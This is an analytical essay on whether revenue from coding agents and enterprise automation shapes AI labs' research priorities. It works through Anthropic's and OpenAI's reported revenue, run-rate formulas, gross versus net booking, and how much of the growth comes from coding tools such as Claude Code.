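# How revenue from coding agents and enterprise automation shapes the priorities of AI labs

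## The claim that paying customers steer AI research, in four premises

AI labs are companies that develop large, general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their sales have grown very fast since 2024. Anthropic alone took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Many observers credit the growth to AI systems that write software and handle office work. Some of them are worried because they expect the labs to put their effort into whatever earns this money. The same systems would then take over much of the work of AI research, and most of that automated research would go into making models more powerful, with much less going into making them safe.

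The conclusion depends on four premises, which concern company accounts, management decisions, the nature of research work and how a lab divides its computers. Some of them could be true while others are false.

### How a lab earns and spends its money

A lab sells the same models through several channels. The most familiar is the subscription, where a person pays a monthly fee ($20 for the Claude Pro plan, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*) to use the model through an app or website. Companies buy subscriptions for their staff. OpenAI also offers a free version of ChatGPT with advertising, according to its finance chief (Friar 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*).

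Software developers mostly pay by use. Their programs send text to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another, and the lab charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A travel site that answers customers' questions with Claude pays Anthropic a small amount for each question and reply. inter.capital ranks the API as Anthropic's largest channel by revenue. Customers who need guaranteed capacity sign fixed-rate contracts instead.

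Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, also resell AI labs' models to their own clients. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). All three invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

Computing power is the largest expense. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it and had revenue of $11.6 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, took these figures from the company's S-1, the registration document companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Labs also pay researchers, engineers and salespeople, though Anthropic has few of them for a business of its size. Fried puts its revenue at $6.6 million per employee, close to that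 of the chipmaker Nvidia.

A lab's revenue does not always cover its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts made public through press reports. Investors have to make up a difference of that size.

Labs use their computers for two broad purposes, inference and research. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the lab's own staff, as when ChatGPT softens a customer's letter to a landlord. Research compute is the computing power that a lab keeps for experiments, training and internal research, such as a thousand chips that run for a week to test whether a new training recipe produces a better model. The two overlap, for example, when a lab's engineer asks Claude to find the mistake in a training experiment, which uses research compute for inference.

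### From chat assistants to agents

In early 2024 most people used these models as chat assistants. Programmers also had code completion, which suggested the next few lines as they typed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the company's in-house institute, describes staff at the time generating short snippets in a chatbot and pasting them into their own files. During 2025 the models became able to edit and run code themselves, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code that February. The essay traces the change with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed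 twelve hours a year after that. By mid-2026 agents were delegating hours of work to other agents.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help. If a programmer reports that an app's export button does nothing, the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns a change for review. The research firm Sacra describes Claude Code as working this way.

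Enterprise automation means AI agents that labs and other vendors sell to organisations to handle office and business processes. An insurer could use one to read each incoming claim, compare it with the policy and draft the reply. The category overlaps with coding agents, since customers also use Claude Code to write documents and analyse data.

When customers pay by use, an agent's work can cost them much more than a chat reply. A chat question produces one reply, but an agent that repairs the export button may read dozens of files, run the tests, fail and start again, and the customer pays for every token. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes part of Anthropic's growth to customers deploying more agents, which complete more steps and use more tokens per task. Higher bills can also drive customers away, and some organisations have already cut back because of the cost, according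 to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

### When AI does the research

Research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. A researcher whose training run keeps crashing might give the logs to an agent in the evening and read its diagnosis the next morning. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, which covers writing code and running the training, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting their results. AI systems can automate one long before the other.

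Capability research aims to make models do more, or do it more cheaply. For example, researchers might train a model to read a 500-page contract without losing track of what it says. Agents can do capability research too. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Staff set the goal and the scoring method in advance. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

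Safety research is work meant to make models behave as intended, to understand them, or to limit the harm they can do. One example is testing whether a chatbot invents an answer when the right response is "I don't know." Anthropic has automated a harder case by giving a group of agents an open question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and letting them propose and test their own ideas. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

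Plenty of work belongs in both categories. Training a customer-support agent to stop making up refund policies makes the model behave as intended and makes the product easier to sell. Anyone measuring how a lab divides its effort has to decide how to classify such work, and the decision can change the totals a good deal.

### Three meanings of revenue pull

Revenue pull is the influence of paying customers' demand on what a lab builds, trains for and researches. People use the idea in three ways, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between them.

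People who say that paying customers steer AI research sometimes mean that sales pay for it. Friar describes a "flywheel" at OpenAI, in which computing power leads to better models, then wider use, then revenue, which pays for more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd makes the same point about the whole industry. This revenue enlarges the research budget but doesn't determine what the lab spends it on. Labs also get money from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors presumably provide this money partly because of the sales, so the two sources are hard to separate completely.

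Others mean that demand determines which abilities a lab trains first. If programmers pay more than novelists, the lab works on code before fiction. This changes the direction of the work even if the budget stays the same.

The remaining meaning is that the product is itself a research tool. An agent that a bank buys for its programmers works just as well for the lab's own. At Anthropic, the typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure overstates the real gain. When a lab improves its agent for customers, it also speeds up its own research, whether or not anyone planned it.

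A hypothetical lab, Larch, shows how each of these can happen without the others. Larch sells a chatbot that suggests recipes and holidays, and it spends the profits on chips for weather forecasting research. No customer asked for forecasts, and the chatbot doesn't help make them, so sales have only funded the research. Next, a hospital chain asks for a model that can transcribe doctors' dictation. Larch moves its training team to speech for six months and signs the contract at cost. Demand has changed what the team works on, but it has produced neither money nor tools for research. Later, before any outsider has shown interest, Larch's engineers build a coding agent for themselves, then sell it to a few small firms for very little money. The product is now a research tool, although customers neither funded the research nor chose which ability Larch developed.

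The coding agent at Larch raises a problem for anyone who argues from real labs, because a real lab may sell coding agents as a result of its plan to automate research, not the reverse. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and Todd calls this their stated aim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", the point at which AI systems develop their own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If a lab set out to automate research and sold the resulting agents along the way, coding revenue and research automation would rise together even though customers had not steered the research. Fear of rivals is also a commercial motive, but it differs from a customer's order, and a lab could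 have it before earning any revenue.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

The worry can now take the form of an argument:

1. Coding agents and enterprise automation are the main source of the labs' revenue growth.
2. Revenue steers what labs choose to do.
3. The abilities that customers buy are the ones that automate AI research.
4. The automated effort therefore goes mostly to capability research.

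The first premise, that coding and workflow agents supply most of the growth in AI labs' revenue, could be tested with a breakdown of revenue by product over several years. It would fail if the growth came mainly from chat subscriptions or advertising, or if only one lab fitted the pattern. Commentators tend to assert the premise without such a breakdown. Parekh attributes Anthropic's rise to Claude Code and its office counterpart, Claude Cowork, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, but both are informed opinions. A figure for "enterprise" revenue would not be enough, because a firm that buys chat subscriptions for its lawyers is an enterprise customer and has automated nothing. Token sales would not be enough either, because they show how much text customers bought but not what they used it for.

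Evidence on whether revenue steers the labs has to come from choices in which they gave something up. If a lab's coding sales jumped and it then moved researchers, chips or training time to coding from projects that earned less, that would support the premise. The order of events matters, because a lab that bet on coding before the money arrived had some other motive. Expensive work that a lab kept up for years without a paying customer, or profitable work that it turned down, would count against the premise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This structure permits a lab to refuse revenue, but only the lab's record can show whether it does.

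Revenue might also steer labs toward cheaper models rather than the more powerful ones the argument predicts. Forrester expects going public to force Anthropic to choose between its innovation plans and results for shareholders, and expects economics to drive innovation more than new functions will. But work that makes a model cheaper to run is capability research under the definition above, so this objection applies mainly to the kind of capability research a lab does, and much less to the amount.

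The third premise depends on whether skill at paid work carries over to research. It would look strong if each new model that did better on customers' software projects also did better at running AI experiments, and if a lab's researchers relied on the same agent it sells. Todd judges skill at long coding tasks to be especially relevant to a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which is a reason to expect some carry-over. The premise would look weak if research depended mainly on something customers rarely buy, such as a sense of which problem is worth a month's work. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between its models and skilled people in choosing goals. The carry-over could also be real but too small to matter much, and Todd doubts that the gains to researchers by spring 2026 were enough to cause a large acceleration.

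Despite its "therefore", the fourth premise does not follow from the first three, because an agent that can run experiments can also run safety experiments, as Anthropic's supervision project showed. The fourth premise also requires the assumption that revenue influences how labs allocate their agents' time in the same way it influences how they allocate their staff's time. Direct evidence would come from a lab's records of how much research compute its agents used for each purpose, or of how it classified its AI-led tasks, which are research tasks that an AI completes mostly on its own from a general instruction while a human supervises. A large and steady safety share in such records would count against the premise.

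Even if records showed that a lab's agents work mostly on capability research, coding revenue might not be the reason. The lab might have given four-fifths of its researchers' time to capability work before it had agents, then kept the same share for its agents. A lab funded entirely by investors might divide its work the same way. Better evidence would come from comparing one lab's records before and after its coding sales grew sharply, or the records of several labs that depend on those sales to different degrees.

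## What a reported revenue figure measures

Judging whether coding and office agents supply most of the labs' revenue growth requires knowing what the revenue was. Published totals for the same lab can differ widely and all be correct, because they cover different lengths of time and some include money that a cloud company keeps. In the autumn of 2026, the available figures for Anthropic's revenue included $4.6 billion, $33 billion, $68 billion and $81 billion, and those for OpenAI's included $13 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion.

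### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules, known in the United States as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The company books the money as it delivers the service. If a law firm pays a lab $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the lab books $100 a month, or $300 in the first quarter. If the firm pays by use, the lab books the fees as the firm's agents use tokens.

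Run-rate revenue, which newspapers also call annualised revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $1 billion in one month can report a run-rate of $12 billion. GAAP doesn't define run-rate revenue, so each company picks its own method. The software developer Willison (2026), who collects Anthropic's announcements, gives the usual method as the latest month times 12. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, some companies instead scale up bookings, which are orders that customers have signed but may not have used yet.

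Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying what pay-per-use customers spent over the last 28 days by 13, then adding 12 times one month of subscription fees. Reuters Breakingviews published this formula in May 2026, citing an unnamed person whom Willison (2026) quoted in a second post. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, found the same method in the company's amended S-1. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and each period has four of each weekday, so the figure doesn't fall just because a month had an extra weekend.

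Suppose a lab's pay-per-use customers spent $1 billion in the last 28 days and its subscribers paid $250 million this month. Multiplying the usage fees by 13 and the subscriptions by 12 gives a run-rate of $16 billion, although the lab has sold only $1.25 billion of service. If one large customer leaves its agents running by mistake and spends another $100 million, the run-rate rises by $1.3 billion. Willison repeats an anonymous account of a similar case, in which a company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no limits for its staff. If all of that fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run-rate.

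### Anthropic's revenue on both measures

Before it filed its S-1, Anthropic mostly published run-rates, often when it announced new funding.

| Date | Run-rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Company announcement, 6 April 2026 |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Funding announcement, same day |
| Early April 2026 | above $30 billion | Company announcement, 6 April |
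| May 2026 | above $47 billion | Funding announcement, 28 May |
| End of July 2026 | above $65 billion | Unnamed source, 17 August |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | Worked back from the October figure |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Amended S-1, 10 November |

Willison quotes the figures up to May from Anthropic's own statements. The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and Ehsan calculated the September one. Anthropic also happened to raise $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but that sum is unrelated to the run-rate.

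Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 was about twice the revenue it recognised that year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, drawing on the filings, lists recognised revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, then $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion for the first three quarters of 2026.

Anthropic released these accounts in stages. The S-1 of 26 October covered only the first half of the year and reported revenue of $16.3 billion. Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz rejects this, because the company could hardly have prepared third-quarter statements to the standard of an S-1 within 26 days of the quarter's end. Anthropic had also told potential investors on 14 October that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). An amendment on 2 November gave the exact figure, $16.956 billion,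 but left the run-rate blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic added the $81 billion run-rate in another amendment on 10 November.

Four times the third quarter's revenue is about $68 billion, well short of the $81 billion run-rate, because revenue was growing. A quarter's total includes the weaker early weeks, while a run-rate is based only on the latest weeks. If a lab sells $1 billion in July, $1.1 billion in August and $1.21 billion in September, its revenue for the quarter is $3.31 billion, or $13.2 billion when multiplied by four. September's revenue multiplied by 12 is $14.5 billion, which is 10% higher. The gap would be 19% if the lab grew by 20% a month, and there would be no gap if it didn't grow.

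Anthropic's run-rate on 30 September was about $71 billion, 5% above four times the quarter's revenue, which is consistent with sales growing by about 5% a month. The run-rate rose by another $10 billion, or 14%, in October, after the quarter had ended. Because the run-rate multiplies usage fees from a 28-day window by about 13, roughly $770 million in extra fees during that window is enough to add $10 billion.

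Recognised revenue shows a slowdown late. It rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, even though growth had slowed to 5% a month, because sales had climbed so steeply between April and June that the third quarter started far above the second quarter's average. Third-quarter revenue would have been well above the second quarter's even if sales had stopped growing. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period in which Anthropic's models had lost ground to its rivals', and mentions claims that customers use the models less in the summer. Sacra cites an Anthropic estimate that price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

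### A report of more than $100 billion

A press report in September 2026 put Anthropic's run-rate above $100 billion, which doesn't fit this series. The company's own formula gives about $71 billion for the end of that month, so the reported figure was at least 40% too high. Anthropic's run-rate was still well below $100 billion at the end of October.

It is unclear where the $100 billion figure came from. Growth can't explain why it is higher than the number in the filing, because the filing describes a later date. A difference in how sales through cloud companies are counted can't explain it either, because Anthropic already counts those sales in full. Someone might have scaled up sales from a period shorter than 28 days. If subscriptions made up about a fifth of sales, as they did over the first nine months of the year, usage fees would have needed to be about 50% above their 28-day average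 to reach $100 billion. That might happen in one exceptional week or over a few busy weekdays.

The reporter might also have mistaken a forecast for the current run-rate, or reported two companies' combined run-rate as one company's. In mid-August, the published run-rates were above $65 billion for Anthropic and above $40 billion for OpenAI, or more than $105 billion together. These explanations are all guesses. The $81 billion figure deserves more trust because Anthropic published it under its own name, with a date and a formula.

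### Sales through cloud companies, gross and net

A better documented correction, to OpenAI's revenue, came a few weeks later. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* says that media reports in late September put the company's annualised revenue at $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its financial backers a figure close to $50 billion. Technology shares fell that day. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the computing company CoreWeave lost 8% and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%.

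The two totals reported for OpenAI's annualized revenue differ because they treat sales through partners differently, not because customers left. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Under gross booking, which Anthropic uses, the lab records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense. Under net booking, which OpenAI uses for certain partner sales, the lab records only its own share.

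If the cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale, a lab that books revenue gross reports $100 in revenue and a $20 expense, while a lab that books it net reports $80 in revenue. Either way, the lab has $80 left to spend on chips and researchers. Both methods comply with GAAP, and the choice depends on the lab's role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Mills takes this account from the accounting professor Francine McKenna.

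The $70 billion was OpenAI's attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method, because investors had asked for comparable figures. Wheatley's source gave the same reason but put the restated figure at $68 billion. A later article, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026), instead attributed the error to a simple miscalculation. The explanation that OpenAI deliberately grossed up its figure is more convincing, because Mills and Wheatley's earlier source both support it.

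How Anthropic and OpenAI compare depends on the method used to calculate run-rate revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic's run-rate of $71 billion was about 40% above OpenAI's $50 billion, but almost level with OpenAI's restated figure of $68 billion to $70 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI in August, based on the latest reported run-rates. Fortune (2026), carrying Bloomberg's reporting from the same week, warned that the two companies might not calculate the figure in the same way.

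Net booking would reduce Anthropic's total by whatever cloud companies keep from sales made through their marketplaces. If they kept a fifth, a share chosen only for illustration, the $81 billion would fall to about $73 billion, since such sales make up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's restatement changed its total much more. If the restatement followed Anthropic's method exactly, partners were keeping $18 billion to $20 billion a year out of about $70 billion in sales. The choice of method affects growth rates less than totals, because gross and net revenue grow at the same rate if the partners' share of sales stays steady.

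OpenAI's own revenue totals from 2024 on come from announcements and leaks. CNBC reported in September 2024 that the company expected revenue of about $3.7 billion for that year. The 2025 total of $13.07 billion comes from Cape Fear Advisors. Friar put annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025.

| Period | Recognised revenue | Run-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $3.7 billion (leaked forecast) | $6 billion (announced) |
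| 2025 | $13.07 billion (leaked accounts) | above $20 billion (announced) |
| August 2026 | year not finished | above $40 billion (press report) |
| End of September 2026 | year not finished | close to $50 billion net (leaked); $68–70 billion with partners' sales in full (leaked) |

None of these figures comes from a securities filing. Anthropic's S-1, however, gives an audited revenue total for 2025, as US rules require for annual statements, and unaudited totals for the quarters of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone exceeded OpenAI's for all of 2025, although gross booking makes Anthropic's figure larger.

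OpenAI also told investors in its October presentation that its run-rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, and that its enterprise run-rate had grown 107%. If that means growth over those three months, OpenAI started the quarter at about $28 billion and grew several times faster than Anthropic over the summer, even though Anthropic's total attracted the attention.

### How far to trust a run-rate

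Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion that Anthropic announced in April. Willison responds that Anthropic published the numbers while raising money, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He adds that the company knew it would have to show its accounts when it filed for a share sale, so a false figure would soon be exposed.

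Those accounts can be used to check the run-rates Anthropic announced. First-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $18.9 billion, which lies between the $14 billion announced in February and the $30 billion announced in early April. Second-quarter revenue annualizes to $46.2 billion, close to the $47 billion announced in May, halfway through the quarter. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to $67.8 billion, about midway between the run-rates for the end of July and the end of September. If Anthropic had greatly inflated its announcements, revenue in the later accounts would have fallen well below them. Zitron's doubts about the $30 billion therefore look mistaken, at least about the size of Anthropic's sales.

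Legal liability protects investors against false numbers, but a company can calculate a run-rate honestly and still leave people with the wrong impression of what it has earned. Liability also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the figure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic states in its filing that the run-rate relies on internal data that no outside party has verified. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 also carries the standard notice that the US securities regulator has not judged the document's accuracy.

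Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, whose fund holds a stake in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in August that when Anthropic's S-1 appeared, he would first look at how the company defined revenue and other key measures. Mills expects public-market investors to prefer actual revenue, and thinks annualised figures suit early-stage startups better.

Anthropic warns that the run-rate is not a forecast, that it can swing with holidays, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. The run-rate can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the same share held in October, between $4 billion and $6 billion of the $81 billion came from customers whom the company might cut off.

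Sales also depend on a few large relationships. The five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in those nine months. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, warns that Anthropic could lose sales and funding at the same time if Amazon or Google, its largest shareholders and largest sales partners, reduced its involvement.

The formula assumes that the last 28 days will repeat thirteen times, but few customers have committed to keep spending at that rate. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar called Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet booked, or about ten weeks of sales at the pace on that date. The rest of the run-rate depended on customers continuing to use the models as much as they had in September.

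## How much of the revenue comes from coding and workflow automation

A run-rate combines revenue from all uses, so the totals have to be broken down by use to test whether coding and office agents supply most of the labs' growth. People do this with four measures: the revenue of a lab's coding product, its revenue from coding through any channel, its revenue from business customers, and coding's share of usage.

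The four measures can differ widely for the same lab. Suppose a lab sells $100 million of service in a month. Companies pay $20 million for its coding agent, and freelance programmers pay $5 million for the same agent. An independent code editor pays $30 million for the lab's models, which it offers to its own users. Law firms pay $25 million for chat subscriptions, and private individuals pay $20 million for theirs. The lab's coding product then earns $25 million, but coding through all channels earns $55 million, because that total includes the code editor's payments. Business customers pay $75 million, a third of it from law firms that write no software. Coding's share of usage also depends on whether the lab counts users or tokens. Programmers might be 10% of its users but generate 70% of its tokens, because their agents use so many.

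### Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. The news digest Mentat puts its revenue run-rate at about $1 billion that November. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement of 12 February 2026 that the figure had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year. The company's total run-rate was $14 billion that day, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of it.

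Claude Code's share of the growth was larger. Anthropic's total run-rate rose by about $5 billion in those six weeks, from about $9 billion. If Claude Code more than doubled to over $2.5 billion, it added at least $1.25 billion, which is at least about a quarter of the increase.

Businesses supplied more than half of Claude Code's revenue in February, according to Mentat. Their subscriptions to it had quadrupled since 1 January, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. The rest of the revenue came from individuals, so Claude Code's sales are not all enterprise revenue.

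The 18% figure for Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue may be badly out of date. Anthropic's total run-rate has grown almost sixfold since February, to $81 billion, and the accounts in its S-1 divide revenue only into usage fees and subscriptions, according to the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026). If Claude Code had kept its share, its run-rate would have been about $14.5 billion in October. It can't have kept doubling every six weeks, because its run-rate would have exceeded Anthropic's total by September.

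### Coding through other tools

Programmers also use Claude inside other companies' products, such as Cursor, an independent code editor with AI built in, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. When a programmer chooses Claude in one of these tools, the tool's maker pays Anthropic for the tokens. These payments add to Anthropic's revenue from coding but not to Claude Code's revenue, so the 18% is closer to a minimum for coding's share of revenue than an estimate of it.

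Copilot and Cursor each reach about as many programmers as Claude Code does. In a January 2026 survey of 99 professional developers by researchers at UC San Diego and Cornell, 58 used Claude Code, 53 used Copilot and 51 used Cursor, according to UncoverAlpha's *Anthropic's Claude Code is having its "ChatGPT" moment*. Only part of the money spent on Copilot and Cursor reaches Anthropic, because both also offer other labs' models. Anthropic gets nothing when a programmer uses Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. According to Sacra, Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot publishes for anyone to adapt.

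A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures gives a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding across all channels. In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about spending on language models at US companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Menlo put Anthropic's share at 40% of all company spending on language models and 54% of the part spent on coding. If both percentages are right, coding's share of Anthropic's revenue from companies is 1.35 times coding's share of the whole market (54 divided by 40). Coding would be 45% of that revenue if it made up a third of the market, and about 68% if it made up half.

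Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if other investors believe Anthropic leads the market. The answers are also a year old and come from managers' reports, not invoices. The more serious problem here is that the result depends on coding's share of the whole market, which the two percentages don't give.

Usage studies can help because they can catch coding that other companies' tools send through the API. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of such studies that sort samples of Claude use by type of work. But coding's share of usage can differ from its share of revenue because prices vary so much between models. Sacra lists prices of $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If coding took 40% of a lab's tokens and ran on Opus, while everything else ran on Sonnet, coding would bring in 57% of the revenue.

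The relation between usage and revenue also changes as models improve. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount, so coding could take a growing share of Claude's work while its share of Anthropic's income fell.

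### What the filing reveals about Anthropic's customers

Anthropic earned $13.1 billion from usage fees and $3.2 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describe the usage fees, about 80% of the total, as money from enterprise customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 80% of revenue comes from institutional clients. The first percentage is based on how customers pay, while the second is based on who they are. A freelancer with an API account pays usage fees, while a company on Claude's Team plan pays for subscriptions, which GeekPark notes are in the same category as the individual Pro and Max plans.

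Individual chat subscriptions can't be the main source of Anthropic's growth, because all subscriptions together made up only 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those subscribers also pay mainly for Claude Code. But usage fees include money from every chatbot, search tool and document reader that customers have built on Claude, and many of these are unrelated to software development.

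A small group of customers supplies most of Anthropic's revenue. At the end of 2023, about 20 organisations had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. That number rose to more than 950 in September 2025 and more than 11,900 a year later. According to Sacra, these customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, over the twelve months to September 2026, an average of $2.2 million each. The remaining 40 million or so customers spent about $230 each. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year when Anthropic announced its February funding, and MediaPost put the number at more than 1,000 by the time the company filed its draft registration.

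The share of Anthropic's revenue from its five biggest customers has fallen as other accounts have grown. They supplied about a quarter of revenue over the nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If one of the five were a maker of coding tools, a large amount of Anthropic's usage fees would be coding revenue.

Anthropic's existing customers are also spending far more. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers that spent $1 million a year ago now spends about $9 million. Anthropic excludes Pro and Max plans because their prices are fixed, so their revenue can't grow this way. Agents are a plausible cause of the increase, but a bank that went from one Claude project to nine would produce the same number, even if none of them involved code.

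Anthropic compared spending by two groups of users on Claude Enterprise, its plan for larger organisations, in the third quarter of 2026. Those who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about twenty times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. GeekPark describes both groups correctly in the body of its article, but its summary applies the twentyfold figure to companies' Claude Code users in general, not just the top 5%.

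Comparing one group's average spending with that of another group's biggest spenders would show a large gap even if the two groups were identical. If 95 of a department's 100 employees spend $30 a month and the other five spend $600, the average is $58.50. In a second department with the same spending pattern, the top 5% would each spend about ten times that average.

The people in the two groups also do different jobs. Someone who writes software all day is more likely to install Claude Code, and would probably use a lot of tokens with any other tool. To find out how much of the spending Claude Code causes, Anthropic would have to compare the same people's bills before and after they got it, or give it to randomly chosen teams and compare their bills with those of the other teams.

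The gap also doesn't determine Claude Code's total revenue. In an organisation with 800 people who don't use it and 200 who do, the non-users might spend $60,000 a month in total, and the top 5% of users, ten people, would spend $15,000. Claude Code's total would depend mostly on the other 190 users, whom the comparison leaves out.

Company budgets allow something closer to a before-and-after comparison. The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in June that Uber had already spent its entire AI budget for 2026, which he assumes it set in late 2025, before coding agents worked well. Uber's chief operating officer found it hard to link the spending to specific gains. Evans also describes finance chiefs at many companies being surprised by their Claude Code bills. Amazon withdrew an internal leaderboard that had encouraged staff to use more AI, while Salesforce multiplied its budget by ten.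 These are a few conspicuous cases, but they do show that coding agents raised costs at companies that had not planned for it.

The first premise is probably true of Anthropic. Claude Code alone supplied at least a quarter of the growth early in the year, other coding tools added to that, and subscriptions are too small to explain the rest. The main doubt is how much revenue comes from non-coding software that customers run on the API, because some of that software, such as a question-and-answer page on a travel site, is neither a coding agent nor office automation.

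### OpenAI

OpenAI has earned a much larger share of its revenue from consumers than Anthropic has. Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, including 50 million paying consumer subscribers. At $10 to $20 a month, the range he uses, those subscribers would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year, or roughly 30% to 60% of the run-rate of more than $20 billion that OpenAI announced for the end of 2025. The research firm Emarketer, cited by MediaPost, forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT.

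OpenAI launched Codex in the spring of 2025, a few months after Anthropic's preview of Claude Code. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a post that promotes data from CostHawk, put Codex's weekly users at 5 million in June 2026. That was about half a percent of ChatGPT's audience, but user numbers are a poor guide to revenue. If each user paid $20 a month, Codex would earn $1.2 billion a year. If each paid $200, the price of the most expensive Claude Max plan, it would earn $12 billion. Codex's share of OpenAI's revenue could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 30%, based on the run-rate of more than $40 billion that the press reported in August.

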